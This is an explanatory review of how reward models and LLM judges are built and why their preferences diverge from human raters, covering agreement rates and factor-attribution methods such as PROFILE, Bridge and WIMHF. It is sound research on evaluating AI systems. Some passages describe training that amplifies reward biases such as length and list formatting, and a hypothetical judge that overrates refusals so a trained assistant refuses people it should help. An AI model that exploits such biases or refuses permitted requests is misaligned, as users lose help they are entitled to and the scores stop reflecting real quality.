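# Explaining why reward models and LLM judges disagree with human raters

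## How preferences are modelled, and what an agreement rate leaves out

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT learn how to answer partly from human comparisons. People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and developers train the assistant to produce more answers like the ones people pick. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because human comparisons are slow and expensive, software does most of the comparing. One common substitute for human raters is the reward model, which is trained on past human choices and gives any response a single numerical score. Another is the LLM judge, a general-purpose large language model (LLM) given written instructions to score responses or pick the better of two.

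Reward models and LLM judges often choose differently from the human raters they replace. Researchers have built automated methods that trace these differences to properties a person can name, such as a response's length or whether it refuses the request. How much these methods can show depends on how the reward model or judge incorporates human choices.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

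A preference pair is one prompt with two responses, of which a rater, judge or reward model prefers one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual way of collecting them, in which a person sees both responses and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out a tie. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response was preferred. That response may still be poor or even wrong, since it only had to be better than the other one. The training data usually doesn't include the reason for the choice.

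A reward model turns these choices into scores by way of a formula named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If response A has the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5. The gap is 1 and e^−1 is about 0.37, so the model predicts that people will prefer A 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. A score has no meaning on its own because the prediction depends only on the gap, which stays the same if 100 is added to both scores.

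Developers usually take an existing language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the text into one number, the score. They score both responses in a pair, then compute a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the human's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the human-preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Training adjusts the model's weights until the average penalty over the dataset is low.

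This procedure does not separate good reasons for a choice from accidental ones. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset behind many open reward models. Where only one response had list-style formatting, annotators had picked it 65.5% of the time. A reward model whose only input was this property would minimise its penalty by predicting 65.5%, which means giving every list a bonus of about 0.64 points. The bonus would be the same whether the annotators liked lists or liked the kind of content that tends to appear in them.

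According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the formula also assumes that people's preferences depend only on the difference between scores and that they are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C will also prefer A to C. Both assumptions fail in practice. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce their choices, so a reward model will disagree with them on at least one pair, regardless of what it has learned about lists or length. Lambert still considers the formula a useful approximation, and it remains the standard one.

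### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge can work without this fitting step. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, a 2023 test of chat assistants. The prompt gives the model a user's question and two answers, labelled A and B. It tells the model to judge them impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The model writes a short explanation, then a verdict of A, B or a tie.

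These instructions name factors but do not settle how the judge will weigh them. They tell the judge to reward depth and detail and to ignore length, although a more detailed answer is usually longer. The judge may also fail to ignore a factor when told to. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges on the LLMBar benchmark and found that the more accurate ones reversed their verdicts less often when the two answers swapped places (a correlation of −0.96). The effect of order shrank but did not vanish, so careful studies randomize the order even with strong judges.

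### Where the errors go

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, describes two main uses for them. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates several responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. In RLHF training, the assistant learns to produce responses that score higher. LLM judges are used more widely, largely because they are cheaper than human raters. The November 2026 edition of Lambert's book describes them labelling preference pairs in place of people, scoring assistants on benchmarks, and grading responses against rubrics (checklists written for a single prompt) so that reinforcement learning can be used on tasks with no checkable answer. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and the cost of one from an AI model at less than a cent.

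Errors in the score carry over to the assistant's output because training pushes the score as high as it will go. Annotators chose the list in about two pairs out of three, but with the 0.64-point bonus, a list always scores higher than an otherwise equal response, so best-of-N sampling would return the list every time. RLHF pushes the output the same way, though developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which slows the process without removing the incentive. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence of this effect, including a finding that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length in the preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also defines such effects for judges, where a biased judge distorts the comparison between assistants, and developers who tune to its verdicts end up tuning to the bias.

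Reward models can also have biases that are harder to spot than length bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some reward models are sensitive to the writing style of particular model families, so training may reward familiar phrasing regardless of the answer's quality.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise and more bias. In this field, bias means a consistent preference that people do not share. Random mistakes partly cancel over many thousands of pairs, but bias does not, and the trained model learns it.

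### The agreement rate

Researchers usually evaluate a reward model or LLM judge by its agreement rate with human raters, the share of preference pairs on which both choose the same response. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines this rate as the number of matching verdicts divided by the number of items. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen judge and a randomly chosen human agree on a randomly chosen question. For reward models, the same measure is called accuracy. On pairs without ties, random guessing scores 50% on average.

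An invented example shows what an agreement rate leaves out. In each of 100 pairs, one response answers a delicate question and the other refuses to. Human raters prefer the answer in 50 pairs and the refusal in the other 50.

| | Agrees where humans prefer the answer (50 pairs) | Agrees where humans prefer the refusal (50 pairs) | Agreement rate | Picks the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 20 | 50 | 70% | 80 times |
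| Judge 2 | 50 | 20 | 70% | 20 times |

Both judges agree with the human raters on 70% of pairs, which is about the rate that *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) measured between real judges and humans on general chat data. But Judge 1 overrates refusals, so an assistant trained on it would refuse people it should help. Judge 2 underrates refusals, so an assistant trained on it would answer questions that raters wanted it to decline. The two judges agree with each other on only 40 pairs out of 100, fewer than the 50 expected if both chose at random.

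An LLM judge's errors can fall mostly in one direction. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) used an LLM judge to mark answers to legal questions as correct or incorrect, and the judge matched human markers 88.3% of the time. It rejected an answer that the humans accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one that they rejected in only 0.9%. Splitting the errors by direction, as that study did, helps a good deal, but it works because there were only two labels, both known in advance. With free-form responses, nobody knows in advance whether to split the errors by refusal, length, tone or some feature that has no name yet.

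The agreement rate also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that an assistant can learn very slowly from a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, if the model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the assistant is likely to produce. The rate is also specific to the group of people the judge is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that one judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers on the same summaries.

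The evidence suggests that the remaining disagreement is at least partly systematic. If the errors were random and independent, combining several votes would reduce them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested this with a small model from the Qwen3 family as the judge. Going from one vote to five raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the votes tended to be wrong on the same items. Mixing judges from different model families did not make their errors independent either. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, LLM judges agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another, but the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. Errors that recur across judges probably have common causes, though a shared error does not by itself show which property of the response caused it.

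### Factors and what an attribution claims

A factor is a property of a response that can be named in words, such as "refuses the request" or "uses headings". A factor attribution measures how much a factor accounts for an evaluator's preferences, and in which direction. One common unit is the win-rate difference, the change in the predicted chance that a response is preferred when it shows the factor more than the other response does.

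Explaining why a reward model or LLM judge disagrees with human raters requires attributing both its choices and theirs to features of the responses. If judges and raters like lists equally, lists explain many choices but no disagreement. A feature can also explain disagreement when it affects both groups' choices in the same direction, provided the size of the effect differs. Wedgwood and colleagues found that framing a situation in terms of personal growth and resilience, instead of emotions and empathy, counted against a response with both humans and judges. The win-rate difference was still at least seven percentage points higher for the humans, so the two groups diverge on this feature.

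A sentence like "the judge favours numbered lists" can mean four different things, and the evidence for one may be worthless for another.

It may mean that the factor predicts the choice, so someone who knows which response has the list can guess the verdict on new pairs better than chance. Correlational studies of preference data test this directly, and a factor can predict verdicts even if no one can describe it. Wedgwood and colleagues compared several ways of extracting 32 factors from the numerical representations (embeddings) of responses. The methods that learned from the judges' own verdicts predicted best, scoring 0.81 to 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But for each of these methods, at most 6 of the 32 factors matched the descriptions that a language model wrote for them. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a dense vector as a few active features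 out of many, produced 18 factors with matching descriptions but scored only 0.61 to 0.66 on prediction.

A second meaning is that the words describe a pattern in the choices. For this to be true, "numbered lists" must correctly name what varies between the responses, and the verdicts must tend to favour numbered lists across the data. Such a pattern can be real but help little in predicting any single verdict. The evidence is again correlational, but we must also check that the description picks out the right responses.

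Neither of these establishes the third claim, that changing the factor changes the choice. Lists also tend to differ from prose in length and content, and Bharadwaj and colleagues reject simple correlation because it can conflate several such features. Experiments can address this problem by rewriting responses. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds the suspected behaviour to the lower-scoring response, removes it from the higher-scoring one, and runs the same reward model on the edited texts. If the factor matters, the first score should rise and the second should fall. However, a rewrite meant to add a list may also drop a caveat or tidy the grammar, and those changes could affect the score too.

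The fourth claim, about mechanism, is that the model internally computes something like "this is a list" and uses it to reach the verdict. Only measurements inside the model provide evidence about this, and even those are easy to over-interpret. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to classify strings of parentheses, using training data that fitted both a counting rule and a nesting rule. Certain internal attention patterns predicted which networks would follow the nesting rule on new strings. But disabling the components responsible for those patterns showed that some had made the networks less likely to follow that rule. The sparse autoencoder of Wedgwood and colleagues provides no evidence for or against the fourth claim, because it analysed embeddings from a separate model rather than anything inside the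 judges.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of evidence to explain which claims different kinds of evidence support. Observation supports claims of association, while intervention supports claims about a change's average effect across the cases tested. A claim that a particular verdict would have gone the other way needs stronger evidence than either. They find that interpretability research often describes observational evidence as if it supported the stronger claims.

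The reasons that raters and judges give for their choices don't fit neatly under any of the four claims. As evidence, a statement like "I chose A because it was clearer" is more text produced alongside the choice, though it sounds like the third claim or even the fourth. It can suggest a factor worth testing, but the test still has to use the choices, a rewrite or the model's internals.

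## Correlational studies with a fixed list of factors

The oldest way to explain an evaluator's preferences is to list the factors suspected of influencing them, such as length, fluency or factual errors, and test how each one correlates with the evaluator's choices. Researchers measure each factor in both responses of every preference pair. If they do this for people and for a judge, they can see which factors matter more to one than to the other. These correlations cannot show that changing a factor would change the choices.

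*DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) applied this design to human judgments released by OpenAI. The factors raters liked most varied with the task and genre, but raters more consistently marked down outputs that were too short, went off topic or contained invented facts. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (2024) extended this kind of analysis to the choices of language models.

### Scoring one factor at a time

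In *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, Kim and colleagues (2024) call their version of the design PROFILE. From a list of 13 factors, they pick the ones that suit each task. For summaries of Reddit posts they use ten, including length, the number of facts, the share of the post's facts that the summary covers, and whether the summary matches the post's level of formality.

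They measure the factors in three ways. They count words to get the response's length and the share of its words that don't appear in the post. For fluency and coherence, which are more subjective, they use UniEval, a trained scoring model that rates each quality from 0 to 1. For the other nine factors, they prompt GPT-4o. Some prompts ask about the response as a whole, for example whether its intent matches the post's. Others have GPT-4o first split the response into "atomic facts", statements too short to divide further, and then ask about each one, for example whether the post supports it.

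GPT-4o's labels were correct in 43 of 50 samples for intent and 46 of 50 for formality. Most of the errors occurred because GPT-4o marked a summary as mismatched when its content was inaccurate, even if the intent or formality was fine. So the "formality" factor partly measures accuracy. GPT-4o is also one of the judges in the study, so any misreading in its labels could recur in its verdicts, which would make a factor appear to influence those verdicts more than it does.

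The next step is a factor score for each evaluator. A pair is concordant if the evaluator prefers the response that shows more of the factor, and discordant if it prefers the other one. The score is

(concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant + ties)

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of summaries that differ in length. It picks the longer summary 56 times and the shorter one 24 times, and calls 20 pairs a tie. Its score for length is (56 − 24) / 100, or 0.32. A score of 1 would mean it always picked the longer summary, and −1 that it always picked the shorter.

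Ties pull the score towards zero. A second judge might call 60 of 100 pairs ties, pick the longer summary in 28 and pick the shorter one in 12. Like the first judge, it picks the longer summary in 70% of the pairs it decides, but it scores only 0.16. Oh and colleagues removed ties from the human data, so the human score of 0.257 for length means that people picked the longer summary in about 63% of pairs.

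The stronger judges favoured length more than people did. GPT-4o scored 0.386, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B 0.378 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.450.

### Comparing ranked lists

Oh and colleagues measure overall agreement between a judge and people by ranking the factors by score for each and correlating the two rankings. Their main measure, Kendall's tau, is based on whether the judge and the human raters put each pair of factors in the same order. Ten factors make 45 pairs. GPT-4o ordered 41 as people did and reversed 4, so its tau is (41 − 4) / 45, or 0.822. The four reversals were small. For example, GPT-4o gave length slightly more weight than the number of facts, while people gave it slightly less.

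The same model did much worse as a writer. Oh and colleagues asked each model to write five summaries of a post, one for each score from 1 to 5, and treated the summary with the higher target score in any pair as the one the model preferred. GPT-4o's tau with the human ranking was then only 0.156, mainly because of length. The tau between its target scores and summary length was 0.976, so it nearly always wrote more when aiming for a higher score.

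The drop from 0.822 to 0.156 probably overstates the difference between judging and writing. When the models act as judges, the method drops pairs in which both responses show a factor equally, but it keeps those pairs in the denominator when the models act as writers. GPT-4o's five summaries of a post will often all match the post's intent, and each such tie pulls the score for intent towards zero. Two summaries rarely have exactly the same length, so ties barely affect the score for length.

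People also liked the longer summaries more than the low tau suggests. In a small check of 90 pairs per model, most annotators preferred the summary for which GPT-4o had a higher target in 72% of pairs. The figure for Llama 3.1 70B was 76%, although its tau when writing summaries was only 0.111.

Oh and colleagues also ran the comparison on two reward models. Both reward models' rankings of the factors were closer to people's than those of the assistants trained with them, and the larger reward model came closer than the smaller one. They conclude that the mismatch does not originate in the reward models. That fits the earlier point that training can amplify a slight bias in the reward, though two reward models and one task are thin evidence.

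Two weaker judges agreed with human raters almost equally often. Mixtral agreed on 52.6% of pairs, and a version of Tulu 2.5 trained with a 13-billion-parameter reward model agreed on 51.6%. But Mixtral's tau was 0.244 and Tulu's was 0.511, which Oh and colleagues take as a sign that the agreement rate hides real differences in priorities.

Ten factors are too few to support that conclusion. If a judge's ranking were unrelated to the human one, tau would still vary around zero with a standard error of about 0.25. Mixtral's value is one standard error from zero and Tulu's is two. Mixtral reversed 17 of the 45 factor pairs and Tulu reversed 11, a difference of only six pairs. Several of those reversals depend on tiny differences. Mixtral's scores for formality, length, fluency, source coverage and number of facts all lie between 0.038 and 0.073, so slightly different data could reorder them.

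A better example is another judge in the same study, a Tulu model trained with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. It agreed with people on 52.0% of pairs and had a tau of 0.644, with only 8 reversals. PROFILE's data therefore moderately supports the idea that judges can agree with people equally often but have different priorities.

### Estimating several factors together

PROFILE scores each factor separately, so related factors count more than once. Summaries with more facts tend to be longer and to cover more of the post. A judge whose preferences depended only on length would therefore get high scores for length, number of facts, and coverage, and all three would enter its ranking.

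A regression can estimate the factors together. The best-known example is the "style control" on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, giving each model a strength instead of giving each response a score. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the research group behind the site added style to the formula:

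P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B) + g·z))

Here s is a model's strength, z measures how much the two answers differ in style, and g is the weight voters give to that difference. With several style features, each has its own z and g. The fitted strengths and weights are those that best predict the votes, so a model that wins partly by writing long answers gets less credit for those wins.

LMSYS used four features: length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, z starts from the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (word fragments) therefore differ by only 2% on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 33%.

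Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Controlling for style dropped GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

The operators, now called Arena, later added emoji and tone to the features. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and models with a subdued style rose in the rankings once the regression controlled for this. Arena added two more terms in May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). One corrects for voters favouring the answer on the left in a new kind of comparison, and the other for an advantage to models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns of the conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes similar controls on a rival leaderboard, which also adjusts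 for how long an answer takes to load.

These regressions are meant to remove the effect of style, but the style weights are also factor attributions for the human voters. It is less clear whether they reveal a bias. LMSYS notes that its analysis is observational and that length may correlate with quality. For instance, an answer that explains its reasoning step by step may be both longer and more often right. Removing the effect of length would then remove some of the credit the answer deserves.

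### Modelling the judge's departure from people

Style control explains one group's votes. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use a related regression to explain the gap between people and a judge. Their method, Bridge, assumes that each response, or pair of responses, has a hidden score H that drives human ratings. The judge has its own score J, which depends on the human one:

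J = βH + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + …

Each x is a measured factor, such as length. The coefficient β scales the human score, and each γ measures how far a factor shifts the judge's score away from people's. γ is positive if the judge favours the factor more than people do, and negative if it favours the factor less. If γ for length is zero, the judge may still favour long answers, but no more than people do.

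Nobody can observe H, so Maia Polo and colleagues inferred it, starting with the judge's probability of giving each verdict. They read these probabilities directly from GPT models and estimated them for the other judges by sampling 50 verdicts. They converted the probabilities into the score J. With only two possible verdicts, a judge that prefers response B with 80% probability has J = ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. They then rearranged the equation to express H in terms of J and the factors, and chose the values of β and γ that best predict the human ratings.

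Suppose the fit gives β = 1 and γ = −0.5 for length, and B is longer by one unit. The estimated human score is then 1.39 + 0.5 = 1.89, which gives an 87% chance that a person prefers B. The judge's 80% was too low because the judge gives extra length less weight than people do. The same method works for ties and five-point ratings, but it needs extra cut-off points between the verdicts.

Each γ has a standard error, so Maia Polo and colleagues can test whether it differs from zero. Testing dozens of factors at once would produce some false positives, so they use a standard procedure to limit the expected share of false findings. They started with 47 factors, some counted by software and others rated by a language model, and merged those that were strongly correlated.

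The study applied the method to six judges: three GPT models, Llama 3.1 8B, and two open models built for judging. The data came from BigGen Bench, where people rated 2,780 responses on a five-point scale, and from 5,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, three factors remained significant after the correction, each for all six judges.

| Factor | Range of γ over six judges, Chatbot Arena | Direction |
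|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.54 to −2.05 | People favour it more |
| Creativity and engagement | −0.32 to −1.27 | People favour it more |
| Bold text | 0.25 to 0.77 | Judges favour it more |

On BigGen Bench, γ for length was again negative for every judge, from −0.39 to −0.83. People also gave more credit for a positive tone than all six judges did. The finding on length contradicts a common belief that LLM judges overrate long answers, and it seems to contradict PROFILE, where the stronger judges favored length more than people did. The tasks differ, since a summary should be short, and so do the statistics, since PROFILE looks at length alone while Bridge holds the other factors fixed.

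The size of the length effect in Bridge is also doubtful, because the equation has no term for the judge's random mistakes or for factors missing from the list. Maia Polo and colleagues name such misspecification as the method's chief limitation. For example, suppose people's scores are the sum of length and quality, and the judge's scores are the same sum plus random error that varies as much as quality does. Length, quality and error are all independent. The judge and the human raters then value length equally. But because the judge's score is noisy, the best prediction of human ratings is half the judge's score plus half the length. The fit therefore gives γ = −1, which wrongly indicates that the judge is biased against length.

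Random error could produce a false negative γ for any factor that people like, and it would do so across judges because all judges make mistakes. The result for bold text is harder to attribute to random error. LMSYS found that human voters gave bold text a slightly positive weight, so random error should make its γ negative, but all six values are positive.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Bridge with planted biases. They had GPT-4o-mini simulate human ratings, then subtracted a formatting feature from the same model's scores. The estimated γ for that feature fell by exactly 1, as it should. This is an easy test because the planted bias has the form the equation assumes.

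In a harder version, they instructed the judge in words to mark down headers, and the results were less reassuring. The estimate for headers was −1.01 with a standard error of 0.71, too uncertain to count as a finding, while the estimate for lists was −3.06 with a standard error of 0.35. The instruction may have led the judge to mark down lists too, or the fit may have assigned the effect to the wrong feature. Either way, someone who didn't know about the instruction would have named lists as the cause.

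When Maia Polo and colleagues split the Chatbot Arena questions into technical and non-technical ones, no gap on the technical questions remained significant after the correction. This is more likely due to the smaller sample than to a real difference between the two kinds of question, because the estimates barely differed. For GPT-4.1, γ for length was −0.60 on technical questions and −0.55 on the others. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that people and judges differ mainly on subjective matters, but they also warn that the split left less data.

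The listed factors also account for only part of the disagreement. Adding them improved predictions of human ratings somewhat, but rescaling the judge's probabilities without using any factors improved them most.

### A comparison on long reports

Most of this work uses short answers and older models, but *DSArena* (Sun, Huang et al., 2026) studies recent AI agents that analyse data and write full reports. Users of its website submit a question with a dataset, receive reports from two anonymous agents, and vote for the better one. The site collected 2,038 votes from 779 users. Sun and colleagues then had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro judge 500 of the report pairs.

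The judges agreed with the users on 66.2%, 67.2% and 66.6% of pairs. To explain the disagreements, Sun and colleagues measured nine features of each analysis, including its running time, the number of tool calls (commands the agent ran), and the numbers of pages, words, figures and tables in the report. For each feature, they compared how often users and judges chose the analysis with the higher value or, for running time, the shorter one.

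| Analysis with | People chose it | Judges chose it (average) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% | +13.0 |
| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% | +11.3 |
| Shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% | +6.3 |
| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% | −6.8 |
| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% | −7.3 |

The two largest gaps have wide 95% confidence intervals, 6.5 to 19.6 points for figures and 4.9 to 18.3 for pages, but both exclude zero. The gap for words was only 2.9 points, so people did not simply prefer more text. Sun and colleagues suggest that users want to find the main results quickly, and figures help them do so, while the judges look for validation and statistical support. The judges' written explanations often mention validation and statistical support.

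The human rates behind the two largest gaps may not be representative. In the 500 pairs shown to the judges, people chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time and the one with more pages 68.9% of the time. Across all 2,038 votes, those rates were 57.2% and 50.4%. A random sample of 500 pairs would normally give rates within about five points of the full ones, and Sun and colleagues do not explain the larger difference. The full human rate for figures is almost the same as the judges' 56.7%, although the judges never saw the other pairs. The 13-point gap for figures may therefore not hold for the site as a whole.

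Sun and colleagues also looked at 37 pairs in which the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. People chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these pairs, and the judges chose it in 67.6% to 78.4%. This fits the idea that people put more weight on presentation than the judges do. But the judges decided which report was more correct, so some of the disagreement may be about which report was more correct rather than how much correctness matters.

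### Correlated factors and missing ones

Estimating factors together does not fully separate them. When two factors usually occur together, the data contains few pairs in which they differ, and only those pairs can show which one matters. In *Does style matter?*, lists had a weight of 0.111 when the regression included only formatting. The weight fell to 0.031 once LMSYS added length, because long answers tend to contain more lists. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models choose between names and between numbers, warns that the fit may move weight from one feature to a correlated one that predicts better.

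Sun and colleagues found that each of the nine features predicted winning in DSArena's human votes when tested alone, after adjusting for which models were competing. When all nine were in one regression, only running time, figures, tables and generated files still clearly predicted winning. Reports with more words had higher odds of winning when word count was tested alone (odds ratio 1.28) and apparently lower odds in the joint regression (0.81), but the interval for the second estimate, 0.52 to 1.26, includes effects in either direction.

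Bridge avoids some of this by merging correlated factors before the fit. This makes the estimates more stable, but they apply to the merged group as a whole. If length and another measure are merged, the estimates can't show whether people and judges disagree about length or the other measure.

More data with less overlap between the factors would help with this problem, but it would not show the effect of a factor that nobody listed. PROFILE's 13 factors do not include refusal, so it could not have found the gap that Wedgwood and colleagues measured. In their data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave about four percentage points less credit than people did to responses that fulfilled a sensitive request instead of refusing it. LMSYS mentions words associated with refusal as a possible style feature but does not include them among its four.

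Omitting a factor can also distort the estimates for the factors on the list. If judges favour refusals more than people do, and refusals are usually short, a regression that omits refusal may suggest that judges favour short answers. That estimate could be precise and statistically significant. A developer who responded by rewarding longer answers would leave the preference for refusals in place.

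## Studies that find the factors in the data

With a fixed list, researchers can only test factors that somebody already suspected. Several research groups have therefore automated the search for candidate factors in the preference data. The results are still correlations, but they can include factors nobody thought to list.

### Principles proposed by a language model

In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses this process by starting with pairs of responses that people have already judged and searching for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce those judgments.

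A language model first reads each pair with the human choice and proposes principles that would explain that choice, such as "select the more polite output". Many of these principles are nearly identical, so the method converts them into embeddings, groups similar ones, and keeps one at random from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to every pair, voting for the first or second response or marking the principle as irrelevant. The method discards principles that don't help to reproduce the human choices and those that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.

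Findeis and colleagues test a finished constitution by giving it to a language model and measuring how often the model's choices match the human ones on new pairs. This test reveals little about the constitution when the model already agrees with people. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 human-judged pairs, GPT-4o did about as well without a constitution as with one. So they also reversed every human choice and built constitutions from the reversed data. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so the score depends both on whether the principles fit the data and on how well the model can follow them.

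The researchers then used the method to look for biases. It generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, and they picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 pairs. On Chatbot Arena, a principle favouring responses that are "overly lengthy" applied to 97.1% of pairs and matched the human choice in 57.1% of those. A principle favouring numbered lists applied to 45.5% of pairs and matched the human choice in 62.3% of those.

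Per 100 pairs, the length principle gets about 14 more right than wrong, and the list principle about 11. Length therefore ranks higher, even though the list principle predicts people's choices more accurately on the pairs where it applies. A factor that strongly affects only a few pairs can easily miss the final list of principles.

Findeis and colleagues warn that different constitutions may reproduce the same data equally well, and that none of them shows what the raters were thinking. Some constitutions built from the original AlpacaEval choices included a preference for verbose or redundant responses, which the raters probably did not follow consciously.

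### Finding differences before looking at the choices

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces WIMHF, a method that first finds the main ways in which paired responses differ, without using data on which one people chose. It then describes those differences in words, and finally tests which of them predict the choices.

WIMHF first uses an embedding model to turn each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then subtracts response B's list from response A's. The result contains information about how the two responses differ, but no single number in it has a clear meaning.

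A sparse autoencoder makes this difference easier to read. Its first half, the encoder, converts the 1,536 numbers into 32, called features, and sets all but the strongest few to zero, leaving an average of four active per pair. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation of the original 1,536 numbers from those few. Training adjusts both halves to make the approximation as accurate as possible. Because so few features are active, the approximation is most accurate when each feature represents a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as one response refusing and the other complying.

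Each feature also has a sign, which is positive when A shows the property more and negative when B does. Standard sparse autoencoders allow only positive values, and when Movva and colleagues tried one, it wasted features by learning the same concept twice, once for each direction.

Movva and colleagues found that 32 features were enough for their autoencoder, though those used to study the inside of language models can have tens of thousands. Using 128 produced more duplicates and did not improve predictions of people's choices. But on Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, 72 of the 128 features were distinct, compared with 24 of the 32. The 32 features therefore cover only some of the differences in a dataset, and a factor's absence from the list is weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

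The method can only find properties that vary between the two responses. If every response in a dataset complied with the request, for example, no analysis of that dataset could show what raters think of refusals. The raters for Community Alignment and for PRISM, another dataset about values, received the same instruction, but the method found different features in the two datasets. PRISM's responses come from 21 language models, and its features are mostly about style, tone and whether the model engages with the topic. Community Alignment's responses come from a single model prompted to write four answers with "diverse values", and its features are mostly about content, such as whether an answer mentions the environment.

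### Descriptions and fidelity

In the second step, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and writes a short description of how the responses differ. It does this five times with different samples.

WIMHF then tests how well each description predicts the feature's values. GPT-5-mini reads the description and 300 new pairs in which the feature is active. It marks each pair +1 if the description fits A better, −1 if it fits B better, and 0 if it fits neither. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's actual values. WIMHF keeps the description with the highest fidelity and drops the feature if even that correlation is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of features tested.

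The sparse autoencoder did much better on this test than simpler methods. Averaged over seven datasets, 19.6 of its 32 features passed, compared with only 4.9 of the 32 components from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data varies most. PCA gives almost every pair a nonzero value on all 32 components. Pairs that are extreme on one component may therefore differ in many other ways, which makes it hard to name what they share.

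A description can pass the test and still be inaccurate. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The average fidelity was 0.33, which means the marks account for about 11% of the variation in a feature's values. Even a perfect description would score below 1, because GPT-5-mini can give only three marks while the features vary continuously. Still, many descriptions probably capture only part of what their features respond to.

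Three of the feature descriptions for Reddit comments contradict each other if taken literally. A feature described as concise, direct advice without extra elaboration raises a comment's win rate by 31 percentage points, while one described as a long, detailed explanation or a personal anecdote raises it by 29. A third, described as detailed explanations in several sentences, lowers it by 10. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and recommend reading the pairs behind them.

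Reading the pairs changed one of the study's conclusions. On Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, probably because raters were rejecting irrelevant answers rather than environmental concerns. In one typical pair, the user had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response suggested renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to mark down sustainability where it is relevant.

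### The win-rate difference

The third step brings in the human choices. For each feature, WIMHF fits a regression to the pairs in which that feature is active:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βD + γL))

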